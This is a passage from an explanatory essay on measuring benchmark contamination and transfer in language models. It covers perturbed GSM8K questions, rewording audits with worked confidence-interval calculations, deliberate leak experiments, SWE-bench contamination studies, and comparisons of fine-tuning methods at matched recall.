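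Even the drops on new numbers are less certain than they look. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on the 50 new sets with the score on the original 100 questions as if the original score were exact. But a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Desi Ivanova and colleagues used the Mirzadeh paper as a case study in how to do such statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that their differences are not significant under the assumptions Ivanova's group prefers.

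Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis let difficulty vary by template, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly. The data on the other 12 are too limited to rule out a modest drop, so the lack of a significant change is not evidence that those models transferred perfectly.

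They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

A question containing 10 and 100 gets 1 + 2 = 3, so γ rises by one each time a number gains a digit. After adjusting for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The score of one of the eight, phi-2, also stopped dropping when the model could write a short program and have a computer do the calculation, which suggests that it struggled with the arithmetic rather than with the problem itself.

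For two models, the drop appeared only when the prompt used the standard GSM8K examples, and number size did not account for it. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training, but they add that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same result.

Number size still matters for stronger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that every leading model they tested became much less accurate at adding two whole numbers as the numbers got longer. Most errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the digits or failing to carry. A test writer who replaces 48 with 48,731 therefore also changes the difficulty. Keeping the number of digits unchanged in both the question and the intermediate results avoids most of this problem.

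### Irrelevant clauses that were not irrelevant

The largest drops in the 2024 results came from the added clauses. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, into the prompt as a hint. Some models improved a lot and others hardly at all. The prompt already showed the method, so failing to find it does not explain the remaining errors of the models that hardly improved.

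*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reruns this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original questions with added clauses were never released, Opus wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new clauses as truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, scores fell by no more than two points, which could be chance.

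Some of the rejected clauses were clearly unsuitable. In one, a review changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which changes the total and makes the answer key wrong. Another gave a second price for the same item without making clear which one applied. An accepted clause added that some of the boys in a question were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any of the counts.

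The check may have been too strict, though. A clause that misleads one language model may well look ambiguous to another, so GPT-5.5 could have removed fair but hard questions. Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36% of the clauses compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed. Scores didn't fall significantly on the clauses Opus kept either, but Opus was also one of the models tested, and human readers would be better judges. The kiwi question seems to me a fair test of careful reading, since smaller kiwis still count, but many of the rejected questions are not.

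Other tests from 2026 give mixed results on how well current models handle small changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 GSM8K questions and applies seven kinds of change in graded steps. The stronger models largely maintained their performance when the wording or format changed, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the questions contained distracting material.

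*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses much harder problems, from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and transforms their text in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about half for two smaller open models. Opus's drop could have come from having memorised the original problems, misreading the unusual layouts, or answering in a form the scoring program can't read. Researchers would need to read its wrong answers before concluding that it had memorised the problems.

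### Changing the rules

Another way to create distance is to keep the task and change a rule that people normally take for granted. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, including addition in unusual number bases. In base 9, we carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15, we start with 7 + 5, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 43. Someone who carries at ten out of habit will answer 42.

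A model might fail because it ignored the new rule or didn't understand it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check. For addition, the check asked what number comes next in the new base. These results are from GPT-4 in 2023, using step-by-step reasoning for the additions.

| Base | Two-digit additions correct | Comprehension check correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 90.0% |
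| 10 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but could seldom add in it. After base 10, it did best in base 16, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use base 16, so the training data probably contained more examples of it. How common a rule is in the training data can affect a model's performance more than how much the rule differs from the usual one.

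Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be inherently harder. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. This objection applies less to their chess task, in which GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. It was right 87.8% of the time under normal rules, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 still answered every question about the new starting squares correctly.

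These scores come from an early 2023 model and don't show how well current models perform, but researchers still use the method. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 on numbers of one to ten digits, with 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and length. Testing each length separately helps distinguish difficulty with the base from difficulty with long numbers.

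A right answer in an unusual base does not show which method the model used. In a sample response printed in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7 by converting them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adding those to get 83, and converting back to 146. The answer is correct, but the model did the addition in base 10. It transferred its knowledge of converting between bases, and the item did not test whether the model could carry in base 7.

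### Items written from scratch

Templates and altered rules start from something familiar. An author can instead write questions from a specification, such as "two rates, three steps, numbers of at most two digits, no phone bills". These questions aren't adapted from the wording of a published question, but nobody knows how far they are from published questions until someone looks for the closest one.

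The author also needs someone else to solve each item without seeing the answer key. If two careful solvers disagree, the question may be ambiguous, and if neither can finish it, some information may be missing. Human solvers are a less reliable guide to relative difficulty, because adding two long numbers may be tedious but easy for a person, while a model may often get it wrong.

*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates versions of GSM8K questions that change the meaning but keep the final answer, so nobody has to write a new answer key. However, a model that still recognises the original question can give the remembered answer. The method can also start from *GSM-Symbolic* questions, whose numbers and answers have already been changed, so recalling the GSM8K answer helps much less.

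Multiple-choice questions need extra care because their wrong options also depend on the numbers. Suppose the original phone question offers these four options, where each wrong option matches a likely mistake.

| How a solver gets there | Original question | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct method | $31 | $28 |
| First rate for the whole call | $36 | $40 |
| Second rate for the whole call | $30 | $20 |
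| The two rates swapped | $35 | $32 |

If the author changes the numbers but replaces only the correct option, the new question offers $28, $36, $30 and $35. A model that wrongly applies the first rate throughout gets $40, which is not among the options, which is a cue to recalculate. A model that has memorised the old options can pick $28 because it is the only new one. The author should recalculate all four options and shuffle them, since a model may also have memorised that the answer was B.

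## Measuring the gap between familiar and new items

Once an evaluator has both familiar and new items, the basic measurement is a subtraction. A model that gets 90% of the familiar items and 82% of the new ones right has a gap of 8 percentage points. Familiarity may have caused the gap, but the new items may also just be harder. In symbols,

Δ = τ + b

where Δ is the observed gap, τ is the part that comes from familiarity, and b is the gap the same model would have had if it had never met the familiar items. The evaluator can estimate Δ from the scores but never observes b, and needs some other way to estimate it before concluding anything about τ.

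### Separating unfamiliar items from harder ones

People can help estimate b, because they have not memorised either set of items. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, an early study of the gap, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators write GSM1k, a set of over 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They checked that people solved the two sets at similar rates, and that the problems in each took similar numbers of steps and had answers of similar size.

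Some families of models were up to 8% less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others, including many of the leading models of the time, did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps. Harder items alone would not explain this correlation, so some models had probably memorised part of GSM8K.

Human solvers are only a rough guide to b, though. *CleanScore* points out that their difficulty ratings cannot set a limit on how much a particular model's accuracy might differ between two sets.

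An evaluator can also use reference models that haven't seen the benchmark, such as those that finished training before it came out. *ConStat* (2024), by Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues, uses reference models to estimate a model's expected benchmark score from its score on a comparison set. Suppose reference models that score 80% on the new items usually score 84% on the familiar ones. If another model scores 80% on the new items and 92% on the familiar ones, its gap is 12 points. The difference in difficulty explains 4 of those points but not the other 8.

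If the reference models have seen some of the benchmark, their own gaps will be too large and this correction will subtract too much. Models that have not seen it tend to be old and weak, so the evaluator may have to guess how the gap changes at higher scores.

*CleanScore* describes a 2026 reanalysis of the *ConStat* data by Xiao and Cheng, who compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday situations continue, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals. Without a reference model to correct for this gap, an evaluator might have mistaken it for contamination.

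Xiao and Cheng subtracted the clean model's gap from the gaps of models deliberately trained on different material. The corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. It was −9.1 points for models trained on the paraphrases, because the paraphrases had become the familiar version.

### Paired questions and a private control bank

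An evaluator with no clean model can use items that no model has seen. *CleanScore* does this with two sets of questions. The first is a sample from the public benchmark, with two rewordings of each question that keep its numbers, facts and answer. For each question *i*, the researchers calculate

Dᵢ = (1 if the model gets the original right, otherwise 0) − (the share of the two rewordings it gets right)

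If a model gets the original and one of the two rewordings right, D for that question is 1 − ½ = ½. The average of D over the sample estimates Δ. Comparing versions of the same question removes much of the noise, because D is zero for any question the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

The second set, the control bank, contains newly written questions that have never been public. Each also has a first version and two rewordings. No model can have memorised the first versions, so any gap between them and the rewordings comes from the rewording or from chance. This control gap is the estimate of b.

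The control questions may still differ from the benchmark's. In the *CleanScore* audit a language model wrote both the control questions and the rewordings, whereas people wrote the benchmark originals. Rewording could therefore change the difficulty of the two sets by different amounts. The method allows for this with a mismatch allowance, ρ, which is the largest difference between the two rewording effects that the researchers are willing to assume. If the interval for the benchmark gap runs from L to U, and the interval for the control gap runs from L′ to U′, the interval for the familiarity advantage runs from

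L − U′ − ρ to U − L′ + ρ

The main analysis sets the allowance, ρ, at 2 points, a value chosen by judgement rather than measured. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points and 800 questions in each set, the interval contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time with no allowance and 93.1% of the time with an allowance of 2.5 points. A larger allowance makes the interval more likely to contain the right answer, but also wider.

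There are two ways to calculate the intervals for the gaps themselves. The usual one relies on the bell curve. The other is distribution-free, which means it makes no assumption about how the values of D are spread between −1 and 1. Its half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end, is

√(2 ln(2/α) / n)

where n is the number of questions and α is the accepted chance of error, usually 0.05. The distribution-free interval is much wider, but it is safer when few questions have any gap at all. *CleanScore* requires it if an audit has fewer than 200 questions, or fewer than 30 with a D other than zero.

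### Five models with no clear advantage

The researchers audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. They decided in advance to report an advantage from familiarity only if the interval for a model's gap excluded zero both before and after correction for the control gap and mismatch.

No model passed both tests on either benchmark. These are the GSM8K results, with 95% margins.

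| Model | Original questions | Rewordings | Gap in points | Control gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.0% | 70.5% | 1.5 ± 4.5 | 1.7 ± 8.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 47.5% | 43.0% | 4.5 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 11.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 82.0% | 80.3% | 1.8 ± 3.5 | 0.8 ± 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5% | 50.0% | −2.5 ± 5.5 | 3.3 ± 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 71.5% | −0.5 ± 4.7 | −1.7 ± 5.2 |

Some of these scores are too low because the researchers limited each answer to 320 tokens, which cut off about 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The model's score on the original questions rose from 71% to 93% with a limit of 768 tokens and a scoring program that accepted its usual answer format. The gap hardly changed, but it could have if the rewordings had led the model to write longer answers.

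To find out how often the audit would detect a real advantage, the researchers added artificial advantages of known size to their data. With a 10-point advantage, the interval for the GSM8K gap excluded zero in 96% of simulated audits, but only 5% of the audits passed the full rule. On ARC, 11% passed it.

The small control banks, with 60 arithmetic questions and 40 science questions, were a large part of the problem. But even with 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the full rule would detect a 10-point advantage on GSM8K only 58% of the time. In audits with no added advantage, the rule reported one at most 0.4% of the time. A reported advantage is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no advantage exists.

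The audit also gives a reason to measure scores directly instead of relying on signs of recognition, which need not mean a higher score. Phi-3-mini assigned higher probabilities to its chosen answers on the original ARC questions than on the rewordings, which another detection method would flag as contamination. Yet it got 59.5% of the originals and 59.8% of the rewordings right. The difference in probability would not have been significant after correcting for the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested.

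### What rewording fails to detect

A model that has trained on a question may also do better on rewordings of it. If so, its scores on the original and reworded questions both rise, and the gap between them understates the contamination. Researchers have measured this effect by deliberately adding test questions to a model's training data.

The study fine-tuned four models, each with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, on 1,000 examples that included the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. The training data excluded another 100 questions and all rewordings of both groups. Each model was trained four times, with different random starts.

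Fine-tuning can damage skills that the new examples don't exercise, so the researchers compared the change in accuracy on leaked questions with the change on unleaked ones. In one run of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by 15 points on the leaked questions and fell by 9 on the others, so the effect of the leak was 24 points.

| Model | Effect on the leaked wording | Effect on unseen rewordings | Gap left for an audit to find |
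|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

On average, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25.2 points on the original wording and 19.2 points on rewordings the model had never seen. A rewording audit would detect only the 6-point difference, missing about 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%). The interval extends above 100% because the data are also compatible with a slightly larger gain on the rewordings than on the originals, as StableLM had. The leak raised StableLM's score by 18 points, but an audit would have found a gap in the wrong direction.

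The averages combine different cases. OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on the unleaked questions in one of its runs. Much of its large effect therefore came from remembering the leaked questions while it got worse at arithmetic in general. All four models were small and had concentrated exposure to the leaked questions during fine-tuning. A large model exposed to a benchmark once, early in pretraining, could show a much smaller effect or a different split.

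The gain on rewordings also isn't necessarily transfer in the educational sense, because the rewordings kept the final answer, which a model could have memorised.

GSM1k avoids this difficulty because its problems are new rather than reworded. Remembering the answer to a GSM8K problem, however it is worded, raises a model's GSM8K score but doesn't directly help on GSM1k. Comparing the two scores would still not detect an advantage that extends to every problem in GSM8K's style, just as the second version of the school district's Test B did not show how little its pupils' gains carried over to another test.

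The ARC experiments show how a rewording audit can fail completely. The audit reworded each question but left its four answer options unchanged. When the researchers leaked questions together with the text of the correct option, StableLM gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewordings. Despite these gains, the gap was −2 points, because the model could recognise the correct option, which was identical in both versions.

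When the researchers reworded the options as well, the leak still raised accuracy on the reworded versions by about 20 points on average over four runs. The same fine-tuning without leaked questions changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the gains.

An earlier attempt at this experiment failed because the leaked examples ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A", while the scoring method compared the probabilities of each option's full text. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The model had learned to favour the first option, which it chose 68% of the time. Training on test items may therefore fail to raise a score if the training format doesn't suit the scoring method.

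### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 familiar items right (90%) and 164 of their new versions (82%), with one new version per item. It gets 26 items right only in the familiar version and 10 only in the new one. The gap is

Δ = (26 − 10) / 200 = 0.08, or 8 points

The distribution-free half-width is √(2 ln 40 / 200) ≈ 0.192, or about 19 points, so the interval runs from −11 to 27 points and is compatible with no gap.

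The usual interval is narrower. D is 1 or −1 for 36 items and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 36/200 − 0.08² ≈ 0.174. The standard error is √(0.174 / 200) ≈ 0.029, and 1.96 times that is about 5.8 points, so the interval runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points. With 200 items and 36 nonzero differences, the audit meets both of *CleanScore*'s conditions for using this interval.

Now suppose the evaluator also has 200 private control items. The model gets 20 of them right only in the first version and 14 only in the rewritten one, which makes the control gap 3 points. Subtracting it gives the net gap:

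8 − 3 = 5 points

The control gap is an estimate too, with a standard error of about 0.029, and its uncertainty adds to that of the first gap:

1.96 × √(0.029² + 0.029²) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

The net gap is therefore 5 points, with an interval from about −3 to 13. A mismatch allowance of 2 points widens the interval to between −5 and 15. If the evaluator used the distribution-free method for both gaps, the interval would run from about −39 to 49, which rules out almost nothing.

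| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model did better on these familiar items than on their new versions | Yes, by 8 points |
| It would also do better on the familiar versions of similar items outside the sample | Yes with the usual interval, no with the distribution-free one |
| Familiarity caused some of the gap | Not established, because the interval for the net gap includes zero |
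| Familiarity raised the score by at most 15 points | Only the part of familiarity that the new versions remove |
| The model did not train on the benchmark | No |
| The model relies entirely on memory | No, unless it could have remembered the answers to the new versions as well |

If the estimates stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 530 items in each set for the net gap's interval to exclude zero, or almost 1,500 with the 2-point mismatch allowance. Many benchmarks are smaller than that.

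### Two opposite trends in coding benchmarks

Recent studies of coding agents seem to disagree about whether contamination is becoming more or less of a problem. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found that it mattered less for newer models. They studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects, and removed the tasks whose solutions had probably been in each model's training data. This lowered scores by 42.5% in 2023 but by only 5.2% in 2025.

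By contrast, late-2026 models score much lower on altered tasks. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published *MaxxBench* through Unlap on 20 October 2026. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the comparison with two models.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
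|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The figures are not directly comparable because the 42.5% and 5.2% are relative drops, while the MaxxBench drops are in percentage points. A model that solved 4% of the tasks would lose only 1.7 points in a relative drop of 42.5%, while one that solved 78.8% would lose 4.1 points in a relative drop of 5.2%. The SWE-bench gap could therefore have shrunk as a share of the score while growing in points.

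BenchChecker leaves every task unchanged and compares the full benchmark with a supposedly clean part of it, whereas MaxxBench changes the tasks. A model could do worse on the modified tasks even if it had not memorised the original solutions, for example because its training had made it used to tasks like the originals.

### Were the clean SWE-bench tasks really comparable?

BenchChecker looks for each bug's official fix in the project's public code. Developers usually train coding models on recent copies of popular projects, so a fix still in the code at a model's training cutoff was probably in its training data. The method also tests whether the model was trained on the project at all, by asking it to complete passages containing rare words from the code. For StarCoder2, a model with public training data, BenchChecker identified 98% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly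 flagged 9% of the clean ones.

However, the tasks left after filtering were harder on average. These results are for the leading submission, TRAE, an agent that used the Doubao-Seed model.

| Estimated time to fix the bug | All tasks | Solved | Tasks left after filtering | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 87.1% | 57 | 84.2% |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 261 | 78.5% | 91 | 80.2% |
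| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 45.2% | 25 | 36.0% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33.3% | 1 | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 78.8% | 174 | 74.7% |

Tasks of 1 to 4 hours made up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the filtered set. Applying the filtered set's success rates to the full benchmark's mix of difficulties gives an overall score of 77.6%, which reduces the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2. The OpenHands agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the largest drop among the top ten submissions, and the same adjustment reduces it from 8.3 points to 5.3. Harder tasks therefore explain much of the first drop and about a third of the second.

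Wu and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on memory for harder bugs, because the top ten submissions all lost at least 20% of their success rate on the 1-to-4-hour tasks. But TRAE's score on those tasks fell from 19 of 42 to 9 of 25 when 17 tasks were removed. It had solved 10 of those 17, and the difference between 10 of 17 and 9 of 25 could easily be chance. The similar drops in the other submissions add little evidence, since they all attempted largely the same tasks.

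A shrinking discrepancy could even result from more contamination. BenchChecker counts a task as clean if its fix was no longer in the project's code at the cutoff. But SWE-bench is public and includes the official fixes, so a recent model may have seen them in a copy of the benchmark. If it had also seen the fixes for the "clean" tasks, removing the other tasks would change its score little.

OpenAI is less optimistic than Wu and colleagues about this benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because some hidden tests check for details missing from the instructions. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, and has stopped reporting scores. Its evidence is compatible with BenchChecker's results if newer models have seen most of the benchmark.

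### Were the MaxxBench tasks equally hard?

High scores on the original DeepSWE tasks are less likely to come from leaks in project code because, according to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. The tasks could still have reached model developers in other ways, or the developers could have trained their models on similar tasks.

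The main text of *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports no check that the modified tasks are as hard as the originals, and gives no margins of error for the drops in score. Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every modified one. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, so the precision of the results depends more on the number of tasks, 89, than on the number of attempts. A cautious calculation, which counts each task once and ignores the pairing of original and modified tasks, gives 95% intervals of about 0 to 27 points for DeepSeek and 3 to 28 for Kimi. The drops are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Accounting for the pairing would probably narrow the intervals.

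Even a small change can make a task harder. One MaxxBench modification requires lowercase filenames. If Kimi still solved 83.8% of the tasks but met such an extra requirement in only 81% of those, its score would fall to the observed 68%. The agent might also have overlooked the requirement in a task it had never seen.

Reading the agent's failed attempts would help show why it failed. If it keeps producing the filenames that the original task required, it may be following a habit, like the people in the water-jar experiments who kept using the method they had practised. If it makes other kinds of mistake, the modified task may just be harder. The researchers could also compare the difficulty of the two versions by giving both to models that finished training before DeepSWE came out and to programmers who know neither version.

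## Training models to equal recall and then testing transfer

Auditors of released models have to estimate how much of a model's score comes from familiar items, but researchers who train the models themselves can decide what to teach, as Mayer did by writing the booklets. They can also save copies of each model throughout training, find copies trained by different methods that score equally on the taught problems, and compare those copies on new problems.

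Comparing models at equal recall, known as matched recall, prevents a common mistake. Suppose that after full training, method A gets 80% of the taught problems and 50% of the new ones right, while method B gets 60% and 45%. A seems to produce more transfer. But an earlier copy of A's model, saved when it also got 60% of the taught problems right, might have managed only 35% of the new ones. In that case, B produced more transfer at the same level of recall, even though A taught more by the end of training.

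### Sixty-four programming problems at five distances

*The Generalization Spectrum* applies this method to competitive programming. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every test case, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to succeed. For each problem, the researchers prepared tests at increasing transfer distances.

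| Level | Test | What it shares with the taught problem | Average difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | The taught problem, in Python | Everything | 1706 |
| D1 | The taught problem, in C++ | Story, solution method and type of algorithm | 1706 |
| D2 | The same task with a new story | Solution method and type of algorithm | 1736 |
| D3 | A different problem | Type of algorithm | 1905 |
| D4 | A random problem from the same source | Nothing by design | 2076 |

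In one taught problem, a girl has to cross a maze two cells high, in which cells turn to lava and back. After each change, the program must report whether a path exists. The D2 version is about a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen, and the same program solves it. The D3 problem asks for the smallest number of buses between two cities, which also involves searching a network but needs a different solution.

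GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories for D2. Gemini 3 Pro then solved each rewritten problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original's test cases. This is good evidence that only the story had changed.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the 64 problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a reference solution, including the reasoning behind it. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own programs and received a reward of 1 for passing all the test cases and 0 otherwise. They tested saved copies of the model on D0 and compared copies that had similar scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached a score of about 0.6 after 900 training steps, and reinforcement learning did so after 170. The table gives the share of attempts that passed, with eight attempts per problem.

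| Level | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| D1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| D2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| D3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| D4 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Mayer's binomial experiments each group did better on some items, but here reinforcement learning did better at every transfer level. Because the untrained model's scores differ a little between levels, Zhang and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

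normalised gain = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For reinforcement learning on D1, this is (0.54 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.30 / 0.76, or about 39%. For supervised fine-tuning, it is 0.17 / 0.76, or about 22%.

Which method transfers better depends on when in training they are compared. When both had reached only about 0.4 on D0, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on D1, by 0.41 to 0.34. As its D0 score then rose from 0.42 to 0.69, its D1 score rose only to 0.44. Reinforcement learning's D1 score rose from 0.34 to 0.63 over a similar range on D0. The later stages of supervised fine-tuning therefore look like rote learning, since the model got much better at writing the taught programs in Python but hardly any better at writing them in C++.

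### Equal scores without equal recall

Zhang and colleagues call D0 "exact recall", but a model can pass a D0 problem by working it out. The untrained model already passed 26% of the time, and the researchers had chosen problems it could solve at least once in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning also raised the score on D4 by 13 points, although those problems have no particular connection to the taught ones. Some of its success on D0 probably came from the same general improvement.

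The formula for a score that mixes recall and ability, score = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*, gives a rough idea of how much. If the D4 score stands in for *s*, the success rate on problems the model has to work out, then

*r* for supervised fine-tuning = (0.61 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.50

*r* for reinforcement learning = (0.60 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.38

Both figures are probably a little high, because the D4 problems are harder than the taught ones. Even so, the two models probably differed in how well they recalled the taught problems, although they scored the same on them.

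This changes the interpretation of D2 most. Reinforcement learning gained about 10 points on taught problems with a new story (D2) and 13 points on unrelated problems (D4). General improvement could therefore explain the whole D2 gain, even if the model carried over nothing specific from the taught problems. The 30-point gain on D1 is too large to explain that way. After more training, when reinforcement learning had reached 0.80 on D0, the gain was 21 points on D2 and 15 on D4, so some specific knowledge may have carried over to the new stories by then.

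Reinforcement learning still made the model better at problems of this kind in general, which supervised fine-tuning did not, but that is different from producing more transfer from the same amount of memorisation.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition of memorisation that would help here. They point out that many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorised that text. Similarly, if an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart, the German speaker relies less on memory because knowing the language makes the next word easier to predict.

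Under their definition, a model has memorised a text only if it predicts the text better than it could have done by learning from everything else in the training data. They measure this with the loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability:

memorisation = (lowest loss without the text − loss with it) / lowest loss without it

If a model trained without the text reaches a loss of 2.0 and a model trained with it reaches 0.5, the score is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75. If both models reach 0.5, the score is zero, however well either can reproduce the text.

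The definition of memorisation can reverse a conclusion about which strings a model memorises first. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on strings from an artificial language and tracked three that appeared with different frequencies. When a string counted as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first and the rarest last. The stricter definition reversed this order, because the most frequent string followed common patterns that the model could learn from other strings.

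For the programming experiment, a researcher could split the 64 problems in half, train a separate copy of the model on each half, and test both copies on all 64. For each problem, subtracting the score of the copy that wasn't taught it from the score of the copy that was gives the part of the score that depends on having been taught it. The researcher could then match the training methods on that difference instead of the raw D0 score.

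### More problems, harder problems and lucky runs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 256 taught problems. Reinforcement learning kept its lead on D1 and a smaller lead on D2, but the methods did about equally well on D3 and D4. The far-transfer advantage in the main experiment may therefore have depended on the small number of taught problems. One possible reason is that copying 64 solutions over and over narrowed the model's abilities more than copying 256 did.

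They also trained an 8-billion-weight model based on Llama. When its two versions scored about 0.5 on D0, the one trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on every transfer level, though never by more than 0.07. On D1 it scored only 0.13 and the other version 0.06, because this model could solve hardly any of the problems in C++ to begin with.

The rise in difficulty from D0 to D4 doesn't affect comparisons between methods at the same level, since both attempt the same problems. But it makes it harder to tell how quickly transfer declines with distance, as a model may gain less on D4 than on D1 simply because D4 problems are harder to learn to solve. To reduce this effect, the researchers chose D3 and D4 problems that the untrained model could also sometimes solve, and the untrained model's scores were similar at all five levels.

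Normalised gain corrects for the remaining differences in starting score, but it treats all failures as equally easy to fix. For reinforcement learning, the gain rose from 12% on D3 to 17% on D4, although D4 is meant to be further from the taught problems. D3 problems only have to share a broad family with the taught problem, such as data structures or mathematics, so they may be hardly any closer to it than a random problem.

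The differences are also imprecise because each level has 64 problems. The same cautious calculation as for the MaxxBench drops gives a 95% interval of about −4 to 30 points for the lead on D1 and −1 to 29 for the lead on D3. This calculation doesn't account for chance variation between training runs, which can matter a great deal.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) is the best-known demonstration of that luck. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small component that produced the answer.

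On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model that labels a pair "implies" whenever the two sentences share their words will do well on much of MNLI, but it will wrongly label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across the whole category of misleading pairs with shared words, it ranged from 5% to 55%.

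| Test | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 84% | 85% | 84% | Under 1 point |
| Misleading pairs with shared words | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |

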